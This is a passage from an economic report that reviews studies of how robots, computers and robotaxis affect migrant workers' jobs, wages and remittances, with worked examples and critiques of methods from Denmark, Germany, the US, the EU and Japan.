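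To find the effect of migrants, Mann and Pozzoli used a shift-share instrument, which predicts local changes from national trends and past local conditions. For each nationality, they multiplied the share of its workers who lived in each municipality in 1993 by the number of its workers in all of Denmark in later years. For example, if a town had 2% of Denmark's Iraqi workers in 1993 and the national number then grew by 5,000, the method predicts 100 more Iraqi workers in the town, whether or not its factories were doing well.

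This method works only if the migrants living in Denmark in 1993 had not chosen the towns with the best prospects. Denmark suits it because from 1986 to 1998 the government assigned refugees to municipalities without regard to their skills or the local economy. Refugees were only about 30% of non-Western immigrants in 1993, but many later arrivals settled near them. Mann and Pozzoli also checked that robot use had not been growing faster or slower before 1995 in the towns that later received more migrants.

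They found that one additional percentage point of non-Western migrants in a municipality's workforce reduced the chance that a firm imported a robot in a given year by 0.3 percentage points. About 4.2% of firms imported one in an average year, so this is a 7% reduction. Firms that did import robots also spent about 15% less on them, though this estimate is less certain. The two economists found no clear effect for Western migrants, but they had only a simple correlation for that group.

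They attribute this to non-Western migrants competing with robots for the same tasks. These migrants were more likely than Danes to have left school early (36% against 22%) and to do routine manual work. *Robots and Immigration* (2024), the study's journal version, adds that many were of prime working age. More migrants also meant lower wages for low-skilled workers, which reduced the savings from a robot. This agrees with evidence that ageing countries, where such workers are getting scarcer, adopt robots faster.

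The Danish result relies on import data, which miss firms that bought robots from a Danish dealer. In a survey used to check the data, 1,666 of the 2,090 firms with robots did not appear as importers. These firms were no more common in towns with many migrants, so the gap may not bias the result, but it makes the measure rough.

A second problem is that the effect varies between municipalities. When Mann and Pozzoli let it depend on the share of migrants already present, it was negative only where that share was high enough. They put the threshold at 4%, but their coefficients imply about 5.8%, which is above the average share of 4.9% in their data. The 7% figure may therefore describe Danish towns with many migrants better than it describes a typical one.

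*Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) found a similar effect on inventions in Germany. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved there from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006. They were citizens on arrival and could work at once, mostly in low-skilled jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned them to regions by quota, and those who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits.

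Where these arrivals increased the low-skilled workforce by 10%, the share of patents that involved automation fell by about 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27%. That is about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region, which had about 24. Other patents hardly changed. The decline came mainly from large manufacturers working on their own production processes, and only in regions where workers had been scarce. In regions with high unemployment, firms could already find enough workers, so more workers made little difference.

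The German effect peaked in the fourth year and then faded, whereas the surge in harvesting patents after 1964 lasted. Farms lost the braceros permanently, while German industry may have absorbed the settlers within a few years. Unlike most migrants in this report's main corridors, the settlers came to stay, usually with their families, and so had less reason to send money home.

Whether migrants slow down automation depends on what the machines of the time can do. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) studied American manufacturing between 1860 and 1930 and found that until about 1890, additional capital increased the need for low-skilled workers even more than for skilled ones. Danzer and colleagues cite work by Doran and Yoon, who found that low-skilled immigration to the United States in the early 20th century increased invention.

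### Scarce workers and better machines

In the bracero case and in the later factory studies, machines and low-skilled migrants were substitutes. When migrants became scarce, employers adopted machines if suitable ones existed, and otherwise produced less or switched to other products. In each case, the supply of workers changed first. The greater worry for countries that depend on remittances is that machines will improve first, while migrants are still available.

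The tomato example shows how cheaper machines differ from a loss of workers. Suppose no workers leave, but the rent of the harvester falls from $5,000 to $4,000. Farmers will now pay a worker at most $800, because above that the machine is cheaper. If wages are free to fall, all 80 workers can keep their jobs at 20% less pay. If the law keeps the wage at $1,000, farmers switch all 1,000 acres to machines and employ 50 people.

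| | Workers employed | Pay per season | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| 20 workers have to leave | 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Cheaper machine, flexible wage | 80 | $800 | $64,000 |
| Cheaper machine, fixed wage | 50 | $1,000 | $50,000 |

If migrants send home a constant share of their earnings, remittances fall by 25% in the first case, 20% in the second and 37.5% in the third. In the first case, migrants lost their jobs because of a border policy, and the machine only replaced the missing labor. It would also be wrong to attribute the half million braceros' job losses to the tomato harvester.

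In Mann and Pozzoli's model, the cost of a robot likewise sets the low-skilled wage once firms have started to import robots. Migrants in the model keep their jobs because they accept any wage offered. Mann and Pozzoli did not test what happened to migrants when robots got cheaper. Their estimate of 7% fewer robot adoptions for each additional percentage point of migrants can't be used to predict how many migrants an additional robot would replace.

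Better machines might do less harm than these examples suggest, because higher productivity could lead farms to plant more tomatoes. But the county would have to plant 1,600 acres, 60% more than before, to employ all 80 workers at the fixed wage.

San suggests another limit on automation. If AI replaced many workers, labor would become more plentiful and cheaper, which would weaken the incentive to automate further. This seems plausible for a machine designed to pick lettuce. The limit offers less protection against physical AI, since a company might develop a robot for well-paid work in American warehouses and then sell it cheaply to farms. Low farm wages would do little to slow that robot's development.

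There is only a little direct historical evidence about what happens when a machine becomes available while employers can still hire migrants. California growers could buy tomato harvesters for several years before 1965 but mostly kept hiring braceros. In Denmark, the numbers of robots and migrants both rose for more than two decades. Both cases show that migrants can keep their jobs after a machine comes onto the market, at least while it is expensive or can do only part of the work. None of the studies involved physical AI, which could do a much wider range of manual tasks than a tomato harvester or a welding robot.

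When migrants lose work to automation, wages can help show whether employers automated because migrants became scarce or because machines improved. If deportations or fewer visas caused a shortage, the pay of the migrants who remain should hold steady or rise. If better machines reduced demand for migrants, their pay should fall, unless a minimum wage or fixed contract prevents it and the only effect is lost jobs.

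## Statistical studies of robots, computers and AI in destination countries

Some economists compare places or industries that adopted robots, computers or AI to different degrees, and look at what happened to the migrants there. Mann and Pozzoli studied the reverse in Denmark, estimating how migrants affect the use of robots.

Automation could lower the wages of migrants who keep their jobs, lead migrants to move to another town, or reduce the number of people the destination country admits. These outcomes affect remittances very differently. A Honduran who moves from Detroit to Houston and finds similar work can send as much as before, but one who never gets into the United States sends nothing.

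### How to count robots in a county

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but not by town. Economists therefore estimate how many a town or county has from the industries there:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationwide)

Suppose carmakers install 20 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry installs any. A county with 30% of its jobs in car factories then has an exposure of 6 robots per 1,000 workers, and a county with 5% has an exposure of 1.

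A boom in the car industry could raise both robot purchases and wages, so economists again use a shift-share instrument, based on robots in the same industries abroad. If Japanese and Korean carmakers also bought more robots, the cause was probably better robots rather than a boom in Germany. The method can still mislead if car-making regions were changing for some other reason at the same time.

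### Robots and migrants' wages in Germany

In *The Impact of Technological Change on Immigration and Immigrants*, Giesing (2023) applied this method to 403 German counties from 2005 to 2018, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the comparison countries. The study used wages from a 2% sample of social security records and counted anyone without German citizenship as a migrant.

In counties with higher exposure to robots, migrants' wages grew more slowly than Germans' at every skill level. The table shows her estimates of the effect on wage growth over the whole period, in percentage points, for a county with average exposure, excluding one county whose exposure was 178 times the mean.

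| Skill level | Germans | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.3 | −7.7 |
| Medium | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| Low | +2.3 | −6.8 |

These effects are large, since migrants' wages rose by only about 8% in the average county over those years. Without the instrument, the losses for migrants shrink to between 1 and 2 points. The gap between migrants and Germans is statistically significant in all three groups, but Giesing's tables include no test of whether the fall in migrants' own wages is significant.

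The wage data are also noisy. A 2% sample includes few migrants in a small county, and the recorded change in their average wage ranges from −81% to +356%. The average can also fall when low-paid newcomers arrive, even if nobody takes a pay cut. German factories were already adding robots before the data begin, so Giesing could not check whether the wages of migrants and Germans were diverging before the robots arrived.

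Giesing found no significant effect on wages within manufacturing, which is puzzling because most of the robots are there. But the share of migrants among medium-skilled factory workers fell. Perhaps migrants who would once have found factory jobs took worse-paid work elsewhere, but she also found that migrants were, if anything, less likely than Germans to change sectors in response to robots.

Robots had no statistically significant effect on how many migrants arrived in a county or left Germany. The result for arrivals is very weak evidence, because the margin of error for an average county includes both a complete stop to immigration and a doubling of it.

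### How the German findings changed between versions

The study's claims about Germans changed from one version to the next, while its claims about migrants and robots stayed the same. In February 2022, *Technological Change and Immigration* (Giesing and Rude, 2022) said that automation raised natives' wages. Three weeks later, the abstract of *Robots, AI and Immigration* (Giesing and Rude, 2022) said that robots had no significant effect on natives' wages. A short article later that year, *Robots, AI, and Immigration* (Giesing and Rude, 2022), again described benefits for natives from both robots and AI. The 2023 abstract again reported no significant effect of robots, although the text below it still said that robots raised Germans' wages at all skill levels.

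The wage estimates are identical in the February, March and 2023 versions, so only the wording changed. Neither summary quite matches the estimates made with the instrument, which show a statistically significant gain for medium-skilled Germans and no statistically significant effect for the other two groups.

### AI in German job advertisements

To measure AI, Giesing searched 58 million online job advertisements for terms such as "machine learning", "data mining" and "chatbot". She calculated AI-related skills as a share of all the skills employers asked for, and used Swiss advertisements for the instrument. The share was about 0.1% in 2020. Her analysis covers 2014 to 2019, before generative AI came into wide use, and it measures demand for people who build or run AI systems rather than the number of tasks AI had taken over.

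German counties with more demand for AI skills received more immigrants and had wider gaps in wages and unemployment between migrants and Germans. The newcomers mostly went into sectors that used little AI. Giesing suggests that migrants already in Germany moved into the AI-heavy sectors and that employers filled the vacancies from abroad.

Giesing's estimates imply that AI raised migrants' wages, though by less than Germans' wages, even though she writes that it lowered them. An increase of 0.01 percentage points in the AI share would raise the daily wage by about €8.50 for low-skilled Germans and €2.30 for low-skilled migrants. Her unemployment result is also fragile, because the gap widens within each skill group but not when she pools all workers.

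Wage gains of that size from such a small change are hard to believe. They more likely reflect differences between big cities and the countryside. The study relates the level of AI demand in each county to the number of arrivals, and its listed controls do not include the county's population. Munich has more AI jobs, higher pay and more new immigrants than a farming district for many reasons. When Giesing looked at changes over five years, AI had no significant effect on immigration. The study provides weak evidence that AI attracts migrants and almost none about what generative AI will do.

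### Where low-skilled immigrants live in the United States

*Automation and Local Labour Markets* (Chopra and Mukherji, 2024) studied where people live, using census data for 722 American commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market) for 1990–2000 and 2000–2015. Its instrument was robot use in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. It counted people with no more than a high school education as low-skilled.

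One more robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of the low-skilled immigrant population, relative to that of low-skilled natives, by 4.45 percentage points. Fewer immigrants moved in from other parts of the country, and more moved away. Highly skilled immigrants and natives responded about equally. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, looked at immigrants of all skill levels together and found only a limited response. Chopra and Mukherji think this is because the average hides the response of the low-skilled group.

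When immigrants leave a town that has lost jobs, fewer people compete for the jobs that remain. Chopra and Mukherji found that the wages of low-skilled natives fell by 0.07 percentage points less in a zone with a median share of low-skilled immigrants than in one at the 25th percentile. This difference is very small, and on average natives lost about as much employment in both kinds of zones.

Immigrants lost more jobs than low-skilled natives did. Most of them did not work next to a robot, because they worked in construction and services, the American sectors that added the fewest robots. Chopra and Mukherji found suggestive evidence of an indirect effect, as immigrant numbers and employment fell more where the people around the robots were highly skilled. This would be the theory of service demand in reverse, in which engineers who earn less hire fewer cleaners. Chopra and Mukherji could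 not establish whether immigrants also held jobs that robots were more likely to take.

### Computers and manual services

Computers seem to have had the opposite effect on immigration, attracting immigrants to the United States. Basso and colleagues found that these immigrants increasingly specialized in manual services, and that their arrival weakened the polarizing effect of computers on natives' jobs and wages. In the economists' simulations, unskilled immigration slowed the decline of routine jobs and encouraged natives to move into more skilled work.

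In Switzerland, by contrast, computers mainly attracted highly skilled immigrants. *The supply of foreign talent* (Beerli, Indergand and Kunz, 2022) compared regions whose older industries made them more or less likely to adopt information technology, and found that the regions more likely to adopt it drew in these immigrants. One reason for the difference may be that the two countries had different neighbors and entry rules.

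### Robots across the European Union

*Which Migrant Jobs are Linked with the Adoption of Novel Technologies* (Ghodsi, Stehrer and Barišić, 2024) compares broad economic sectors in 18 EU countries from 2005 to 2019. It relates the number of robots per employee to employment one year later, controlling for fixed differences between sectors and anything that affected a whole country in a given year.

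Ghodsi and colleagues found that a 1% increase in robots per employee was associated with 0.03% fewer workers in total and 0.10% fewer migrant workers. The decline in migrant workers was among those from outside the EU, and the estimate for those from other EU countries was not statistically significant. But the same increase was also associated with a 0.075% higher share of migrants in the workforce, from which they conclude that robots mainly replace natives.

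These results conflict. If the number of migrants falls by 0.10% and the total by 0.03%, the migrant share should fall by about 0.07%. The most likely explanation is that the estimates weight places differently. Large employers such as German manufacturing dominate a regression on the number of migrants, while a small sector in a small country counts for much more in a regression on their share. Remittances depend more on the number of migrants than on their share, so the negative estimate is more relevant.

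The estimated effect is also small. Robots per employee rose by almost half over the period, which by this estimate would correspond to about 4% fewer migrant workers. Migrants' share of employment rose from 9% to 14% over the same period.

The results by occupation are what one would expect from industrial robots. A 1% increase in robots per employee was associated with a fall in the migrant share of 0.28% among craft workers and 0.23% among machine operators, and a rise of 0.90% among service and sales workers. More computing equipment was associated with more migrant workers, while more software was associated with fewer.

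Ghodsi and colleagues had no instrument comparable to those in the German and American studies. A sector that cannot find enough workers may both buy robots and hire migrants, so its migrant share could rise even if the robots had no effect on it.

### Moves within a country and admissions from abroad

None of these comparisons measures how many migrants a country admits in total. Suppose two cities have 1,000 migrants each, and robots in the first lead 100 of its migrants to move to the second. The first city now has 18% fewer migrants than the second, and a study like Chopra and Mukherji's would find a strong effect, although the country still has 2,000 migrants. If robots instead led employers in each city to recruit 100 fewer people from abroad, the country would have 1,800 migrants, but the comparison would show no effect.

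Chopra and Mukherji looked at arrivals from abroad and found no significant effect of robots. Newcomers therefore did not clearly avoid places with more robots, but this does not show that the United States would have admitted the same number without robots. The EU study has a similar limit, because it removes everything that affects a whole country in a given year, including any change in total immigration.

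Limits on work visas can also hide a fall in demand for migrant workers. If a government caps permits at 100,000 a year and employers request 150,000, robots could cut requests to 120,000 without reducing admissions. Once requests fell below 100,000, each further job lost would reduce admissions by one.

Changes in migration rules can easily affect the number of migrant workers more than technology does. Workers from other EU countries made up 1.4% of the workforce in the 18 countries in 2005 and 4.7% in 2019. Ghodsi and colleagues attribute the increase to the accession of new member states, whose citizens could then move more freely. Part of the increase may instead reflect a change in how the survey classified people. In 2017, the share of EU migrants rose by almost two percentage points while the share of other migrants fell by one and a half.

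Comparing countries could come closer to measuring total migration flows. The research project at wiiw, the Vienna institute where Ghodsi and Stehrer work, planned to relate migration between each pair of countries to the gap in their robots per employee and their use of digital technology. Such a study would still have to separate the effect of robots from that of entry rules, since robot use and entry rules changed in the same years.

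The American findings would not apply to the Gulf. An immigrant in Ohio who loses a job can look for one in Texas, but a Nepali builder in Qatar whose visa depends on his employer may have to go home. Losing a job in the Gulf is therefore more likely to end a worker's remittances altogether.

### Why the data leave out remittances

Social security records contain a worker's pay, employer and citizenship, and a census adds where people live and where they were born. Neither records how much migrants send home. Banks and transfer companies know the amounts, but usually not whether the sender's employer has bought robots. Official remittance statistics cover whole countries, so economists can't match them to counties or industries.

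These studies can at best infer remittances from earnings. If robots reduced the wage growth of low-skilled migrants in Germany by 6.8 percentage points, and the number of migrants and the share of earnings they send home stayed the same, their remittances would be about 6% lower than without robots (6.8 / 108 ≈ 0.06, using the average wage growth of 8%). But migrants might have spent less on themselves to protect the amount they send their families, and the wage data cannot show whether they did.

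These studies also cover only one of the destinations that matter most to remittance-dependent economies, the United States, and the US studies deal with industrial robots and computers. The others cover Switzerland, Germany and the rest of the EU, which are not the main destinations for workers from Tajikistan, Honduras or Nepal.

### Generative AI

The estimates described above use data from 2019 or earlier, and ChatGPT was released in 2022, so they cannot show how generative AI has affected migrants who work as programmers, translators or accountants. Measuring that effect would require records of these migrants' jobs and pay from 2023 onward and a comparison group of natives in the same occupations.

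Recent totals for Germany show no collapse in demand for migrants. The number of foreign workers rose by 194,000 in a year to more than 5.9 million in 2025, while the number of German workers fell, according to tuenews' *The German Labor Market Needs Immigration* (2026). Foreign-born workers held 45.7% of cleaning jobs and nearly 44% of food production jobs. Chatbots do neither kind of work, so these figures would probably be similar even if generative AI were already replacing migrants in offices.

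## Machines now in use in the jobs migrants do

The studies of robots and computers end in 2019 or earlier, when machines did little manual work outside factories and farms. Since then, physical AI has come into routine use in one large migrant occupation, driving. In crop work, construction, elder care, domestic work and seafaring, machines do only some of the tasks.

A machine is in routine use when customers pay for its work and nobody stands by to take over. A self-driving taxi does not yet save labor if an employee still sits behind the wheel. Plans to buy self-driving taxis, even thousands of them, don't save labor yet either.

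### Crop work

About two thirds of hired crop workers in the United States were born abroad, most of them in Mexico. Machines have long harvested grain, nuts and sugar beets, and they have harvested canning tomatoes since the 1960s. People still pick most fresh strawberries by hand, because the berries on one plant ripen on different days, hide under leaves and bruise easily. Thinning and weeding are easier to automate, because a machine that hits the wrong plant destroys a seedling rather than a crop ready for sale. Growers of lettuce and other vegetables already use camera-guided machines for both tasks.

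Short seasons also limit the use of harvesting robots. Suppose a picking robot costs $40,000 a year to own and run, and does the work of two people who each cost $20 an hour. It saves $40 an hour, so it must work 1,000 hours a year to break even. If the harvest lasts ten weeks and the robot works 50 hours a week, it saves only $20,000 in labor, and the grower loses $20,000 overall. A robot that could pick several crops in turn, or work through the night, might break even without picking any faster.

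Harvesting took about half of the working hours on the farms San studied, so weeding machines do not replace migrants' largest task, at least in crops that people still pick by hand.

### Driving and delivery

Immigrants do much of the app-based driving in large American cities. In New York they made up 86% of ride-hailing drivers in a 2018 study cited in NELP's *App-based workers speak*, and many came from the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. In San Francisco they made up 56% of ride-hailing and delivery workers, according to *On-demand and on-the-edge* (Benner, Johansson and colleagues, 2020). Nearly half of the workers surveyed for that paper supported other people with their earnings, though the published findings do not show how many of those people lived abroad.

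Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver in the car. It had at least 3,800 of them in 13 metropolitan areas in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix.

The figure in the title of Herger's post is probably too high. It is extrapolated from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco area alone. State data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that Waymo completed only 1,528,823 driverless rides in all of California that September, or about 24 a day for each car in the state. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 2.8 million rides a month, or 650,000 a week. Quartz had reported 400,000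 a week earlier in the year.

Judging how large this is requires the number of immigrant drivers in the same cities, which is hard to find. *Economic Impact of App-Based Rideshare and Delivery Network Platforms in California, 2023* (Lewin, Hamm and Kim, 2025), an analysis commissioned by an industry coalition, counted about 1.6 million driver accounts in the state, of which only 7% were active for 20 hours a week or more. Benner and colleagues found that 71% of workers in San Francisco worked more than 30 hours a week. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lewin and colleagues gave every account the same weight, even if someone used it only twice, and left out time spent waiting for a request. The San Francisco survey represented the work being done, so people who drove all week counted for more. Regular drivers matter most for remittances because they earn most of the money.

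The table below gives a rough estimate of their number. The estimate divides the 7% of California accounts with at least 20 hours a week (112,000) among regions in proportion to sales by restaurants and shops on the delivery apps, and assumes that immigrants hold 56% of them in every region.

| | San Francisco and San Jose | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, September 2026 | over 1,200 | over 900 |
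| Regular driver accounts, 2023 | about 26,000 | about 44,000 |
| Accounts of immigrants | about 15,000 | about 25,000 |

The San Francisco area therefore has about 12 regular immigrant accounts per robotaxi, and Los Angeles has about 27. The true ratios of immigrant drivers to robotaxis are lower, because the accounts include delivery workers and anyone who drives for both Uber and Lyft is counted twice.

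If a ride takes half an hour, including the trip to the passenger, a robotaxi that gives 24 rides a day works 84 hours a week, about as much as two full-time drivers. Waymo's rides in California would then equal the work of some 4,500 full-time drivers, perhaps 2,500 of them immigrants. Drivers in the state earned $10 billion from rides and deliveries in 2023, at $37.40 per hour spent with a customer or on the way to one, which implies 267 million such hours. At the September pace, Waymo's rides would amount to about 3% of that total. The loss to drivers is smaller, because some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

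Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Waymo is financing the plan partly with $5 billion of new debt. If all 20,000 cars were as busy as those in California, they could do the work of about 42,000 full-time drivers, but each additional car may get fewer passengers.

#### What has happened to drivers' pay

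Gridwise Analytics (2026), a firm that collects data from ride-hailing drivers, compared five cities that have robotaxis with the whole country. From early 2024 to late 2025, human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in the five cities and 2.56% nationwide. The larger fall in the five cities is consistent with robotaxis taking some of the passengers, although the difference is less than three percentage points.

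A later analysis, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers data up to the second quarter of 2026. It found, however, that drivers in San Francisco, the city with the most robotaxis, earned 16% more per quarter than two years before. The median price of a ride stayed at $16.95, while the fee that Uber or Lyft kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Subtracting the fee from the price suggests that drivers got roughly 10% more per trip. The platforms may have given up part of their income to keep drivers from leaving, since an app with long waiting times would lose customers to Waymo. Average earnings can also rise when occasional drivers quit.

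In Los Angeles, the platforms' fee rate fell by 3.3%, compared with 46% in San Francisco. Drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also draws on Gridwise data. In San Francisco, Waymo's arrival coincided with higher earnings. Gridwise warns that its comparison of markets cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes. The figures also don't distinguish immigrants from other drivers, so they can't show whether anyone sent less money home.

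#### Costs, pilots and other countries

Robotaxis have not yet attracted passengers through lower fares. In San Francisco, Waymo charged about 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft, down from a premium of 30–40% in mid-2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Fares are a poor guide to costs, because a company can charge more for a ride that people prefer. But Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, Hubbard reports, and the company has to pay for those miles too.

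Robotaxis compete with human drivers who work for low pay. In Benner and colleagues' survey, ride-hailing drivers took in $900 a week on average, and as little as $360 after the full costs of the car. Drivers with no better job available may accept even less. If they do, robotaxis would reduce remittances by lowering drivers' earnings before they reduced the number of drivers.

Drivers also lift suitcases, help frail passengers to the door and deal with whatever goes wrong. Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student who worked on a study of robotaxis, makes this point in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), which concludes that robotaxis may not replace all drivers soon. Similarly, a self-driving car can bring a meal to an apartment building but cannot carry it up to the fourth floor.

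London's robotaxis were still at the pilot stage in September 2026. Uber began there with 15 cars, each with a human safety driver, according to Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*. The city has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, a total of about 8,000 for every car in the pilot. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) calls the drivers' outlook bleak. An industry analyst quoted in the newspaper's *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) expects concern about jobs to affect how fast the cars spread, even if the technology is ready.

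For remittance-dependent economies, Moscow and the Gulf cities matter more than London. Uber and the Chinese company WeRide began driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. Nearly all taxi drivers in the United Arab Emirates are migrants. In Russia, new legal restrictions are a more immediate threat to Central Asian drivers and couriers than automation is. The Insider's *Robots and migrants* describes thousands of migrants about to lose such jobs amid these restrictions, which are unrelated to robotaxis.

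### Construction

Immigrants make up about a quarter of construction workers in the United States and nearly all laborers on Gulf building sites. Contractors can buy or rent machines that print floor plans onto concrete, drill holes in ceilings, tie reinforcing bars, finish drywall or lay blocks. Each machine does one task and works best on a large, flat, uncluttered surface. A worker has to bring it to the site, set it up, supply it with material and finish the corners.

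The number of jobs such a machine replaces depends on how much of the total work its task takes up. If a crew of 20 spends 5% of its time drilling ceilings, a robot that does all the drilling saves the work of one person, minus the time someone spends moving it from room to room. A bricklaying machine could save more labor where walls are brick, as in the earlier example of the Gulf builder, but very little on a tower of glass and concrete.

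Construction firms can also automate by moving the work indoors. A factory that makes wall panels or whole bathrooms can use ordinary industrial robots, because the parts reach the robot in the same position every time. Migrants on the building site then lose hours to robots that could not work there. They would keep the work only if the factory hired them, which is doubtful when the factory is in another country or their visas tie them to a building contractor.

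### Elder care

Immigrants make up more than a quarter of the workers who provide hands-on long-term care in the United States. Japan long discouraged immigration but has opened its care sector to migrants, first through agreements with Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, and then through a new visa in 2019. It also subsidizes robots, so its nursing homes are the best place to study whether machines and care workers replace or complement each other.

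*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% of them had at least one robot. The government counts a machine as a robot if it senses something, makes a decision and acts on it, and most of those in use were modest. About 15% of the homes had monitors that alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed, 8% had devices, some worn on the body, that help workers lift people, and 5% had aids for walking, bathing or using the toilet.

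Nursing homes that cannot find staff have more reason to buy robots, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies among Japan's prefectures. A subsidy typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Homes in prefectures that planned to subsidize more robots per home were more likely to have one. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets beforehand, so the economists treat the extra robots as unrelated to local staffing problems. They also controlled for wages, unemployment, the number of old people and managers' reports of labor shortages nearby.

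By this method, adopting robots led to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The whole increase was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of 12. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not statistically significant. About a third of all homes reported trouble keeping workers, but homes with robots were less likely to do so. This fits the idea that robots make a physically hard job more bearable.

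The survey did not record hours worked, so the staffing figures count only people. A home that replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers has one more employee but no more paid work. There is some reason to suspect this happened. A 28% rise means about 12 more care workers in an average home, yet robots had no significant effect on revenue, and the government sets the prices. It is hard to see how a home could pay for that much extra work after buying a few bed monitors. Eggleston and colleagues say that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. The title of a summary from their research center at Stanford, APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, therefore overstates the evidence.

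The study found almost no effect on the hiring of migrants. Homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants and to plan to hire more, but this correlation disappeared when the economists used the subsidies to isolate the effect of robots. It probably arose because homes short of staff both used robots and hired immigrants. The data also predate the 2019 visa. If most of the new jobs are part-time, they would do little for a Vietnamese or Filipino care worker who needs a full-time contract to qualify for a visa and have money left to send home.

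In a follow-up study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and recorded which tasks the robots did. Robots took over a growing share of specific tasks, and care workers shifted to what the economists call "human touch" work. Employment again rose with robot use, but by far less than in the earlier study. Doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff. The study had no instrumental variable to isolate the effect of robots, so better-run homes might simply have had more robots and more staff. Residents in homes with robots had fewer pressure sores and spent less time in restraints, but robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

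Judging by the two studies, early care robots probably did not cause large job losses in Japan. The homes were nonprofit and nearly full, and the country expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. A for-profit home with enough applicants might cut staff if it had a robot that, unlike a bed monitor, could wash, dress and lift residents without help.

### Domestic work

In the Gulf states and Hong Kong, most live-in domestic workers are migrants. The machines routinely used in homes are mainly robot vacuum cleaners and mowers, plus older appliances such as dishwashers. A maid in Dubai may cook, iron, clean bathrooms and watch a toddler in the same hour. A robot vacuum cleaner saves her some time, but the family will probably give her other work to fill it.

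HKPinoyTV's *Filipino Migrant Workers Face Growing Challenges in 2026* lists automation among the causes of falling demand for Filipinos in domestic and manual work abroad, but it doesn't identify any machines or give a number of lost jobs. Its more concrete claim is that employers did not renew the contracts of many Filipinos, including domestic workers, after several governments tightened visa rules and favored local hires. The documented threat to these workers is government policy, as it is for Central Asian drivers in Russia.

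A general household robot would need to handle unfamiliar objects in thousands of different homes and work safely around children. It would also have to cost less than a migrant's wage, which is a few hundred dollars a month in the Gulf but perhaps $30 an hour in California. Mexican and Central American cleaners could therefore lose work well before Filipino maids do.

### Seafaring

Shipping companies recruit much of their crew from the Philippines, India and Indonesia, wherever the ship is registered. Software already helps to steer, plan routes and watch for other vessels. A few ships can in principle operate with more automation. The *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship built to sail without a crew, still had people on board when it entered service on a short Norwegian route in 2022.

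A large cargo ship usually has a crew of around 20. Automating the bridge watch would affect only some of them, because the others repair engines, handle mooring lines, clean, paint and cook. Far from land, the crew also has to put out fires and fix whatever breaks. On a coastal route, a repair team can reach the ship within hours, so owners could remove the crew there first. Long ocean voyages, which employ far more Filipino seafarers, would come later. Wages are also a small part of a large ship's running costs, so removing the crew would save the owner little while putting the cargo at risk.

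### Which jobs machines are reaching first

Machines are already replacing migrants in some driving work, in American cities with large robotaxi fleets, and in some crop work, such as weeding. They are close to doing so in construction and the picking of delicate fruit, where they can do some of the tasks but cost, setup time and short seasons still limit their use. Present evidence suggests they are not close in hands-on elder care, domestic work or crewing ocean-going ships, although workers in all three use machines to help them.

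The order in which machines arrived could change quickly because it depended on where companies started. They began with robotaxis in rich cities, many with mild weather, where human drivers are expensive. How drivers fared there is a poor predictor of what would happen in Moscow in January, or in Dubai, where drivers earn much less.

Small fleets also can't show how large ones would affect wages. When robotaxis do a few percent of the work, a displaced driver can deliver meals or drive at other hours, but if robotaxis did half of it, thousands of drivers would be looking for the same alternatives at once. Uber and Lyft's lower fees in San Francisco may not last either. The companies lowered them while they still needed human drivers, and Uber planned to have robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026.

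## Measures of AI exposure, at home and through remittances

Machines still do little of the work of most migrants, so past job losses are a poor guide to which sending countries AI puts most at risk. To look further ahead, researchers use exposure scores, which are based on what current AI could do rather than on what employers already use. Most recent scores cover only generative AI, however, so bricklayers can score low even if robots can lay bricks.

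### From tasks to countries

An occupation's exposure score starts with a list of its tasks. A payroll clerk, for example, enters hours, checks deductions and answers questions from staff. People or an AI model rate how much of each task current AI could do, and the average rating becomes the score.

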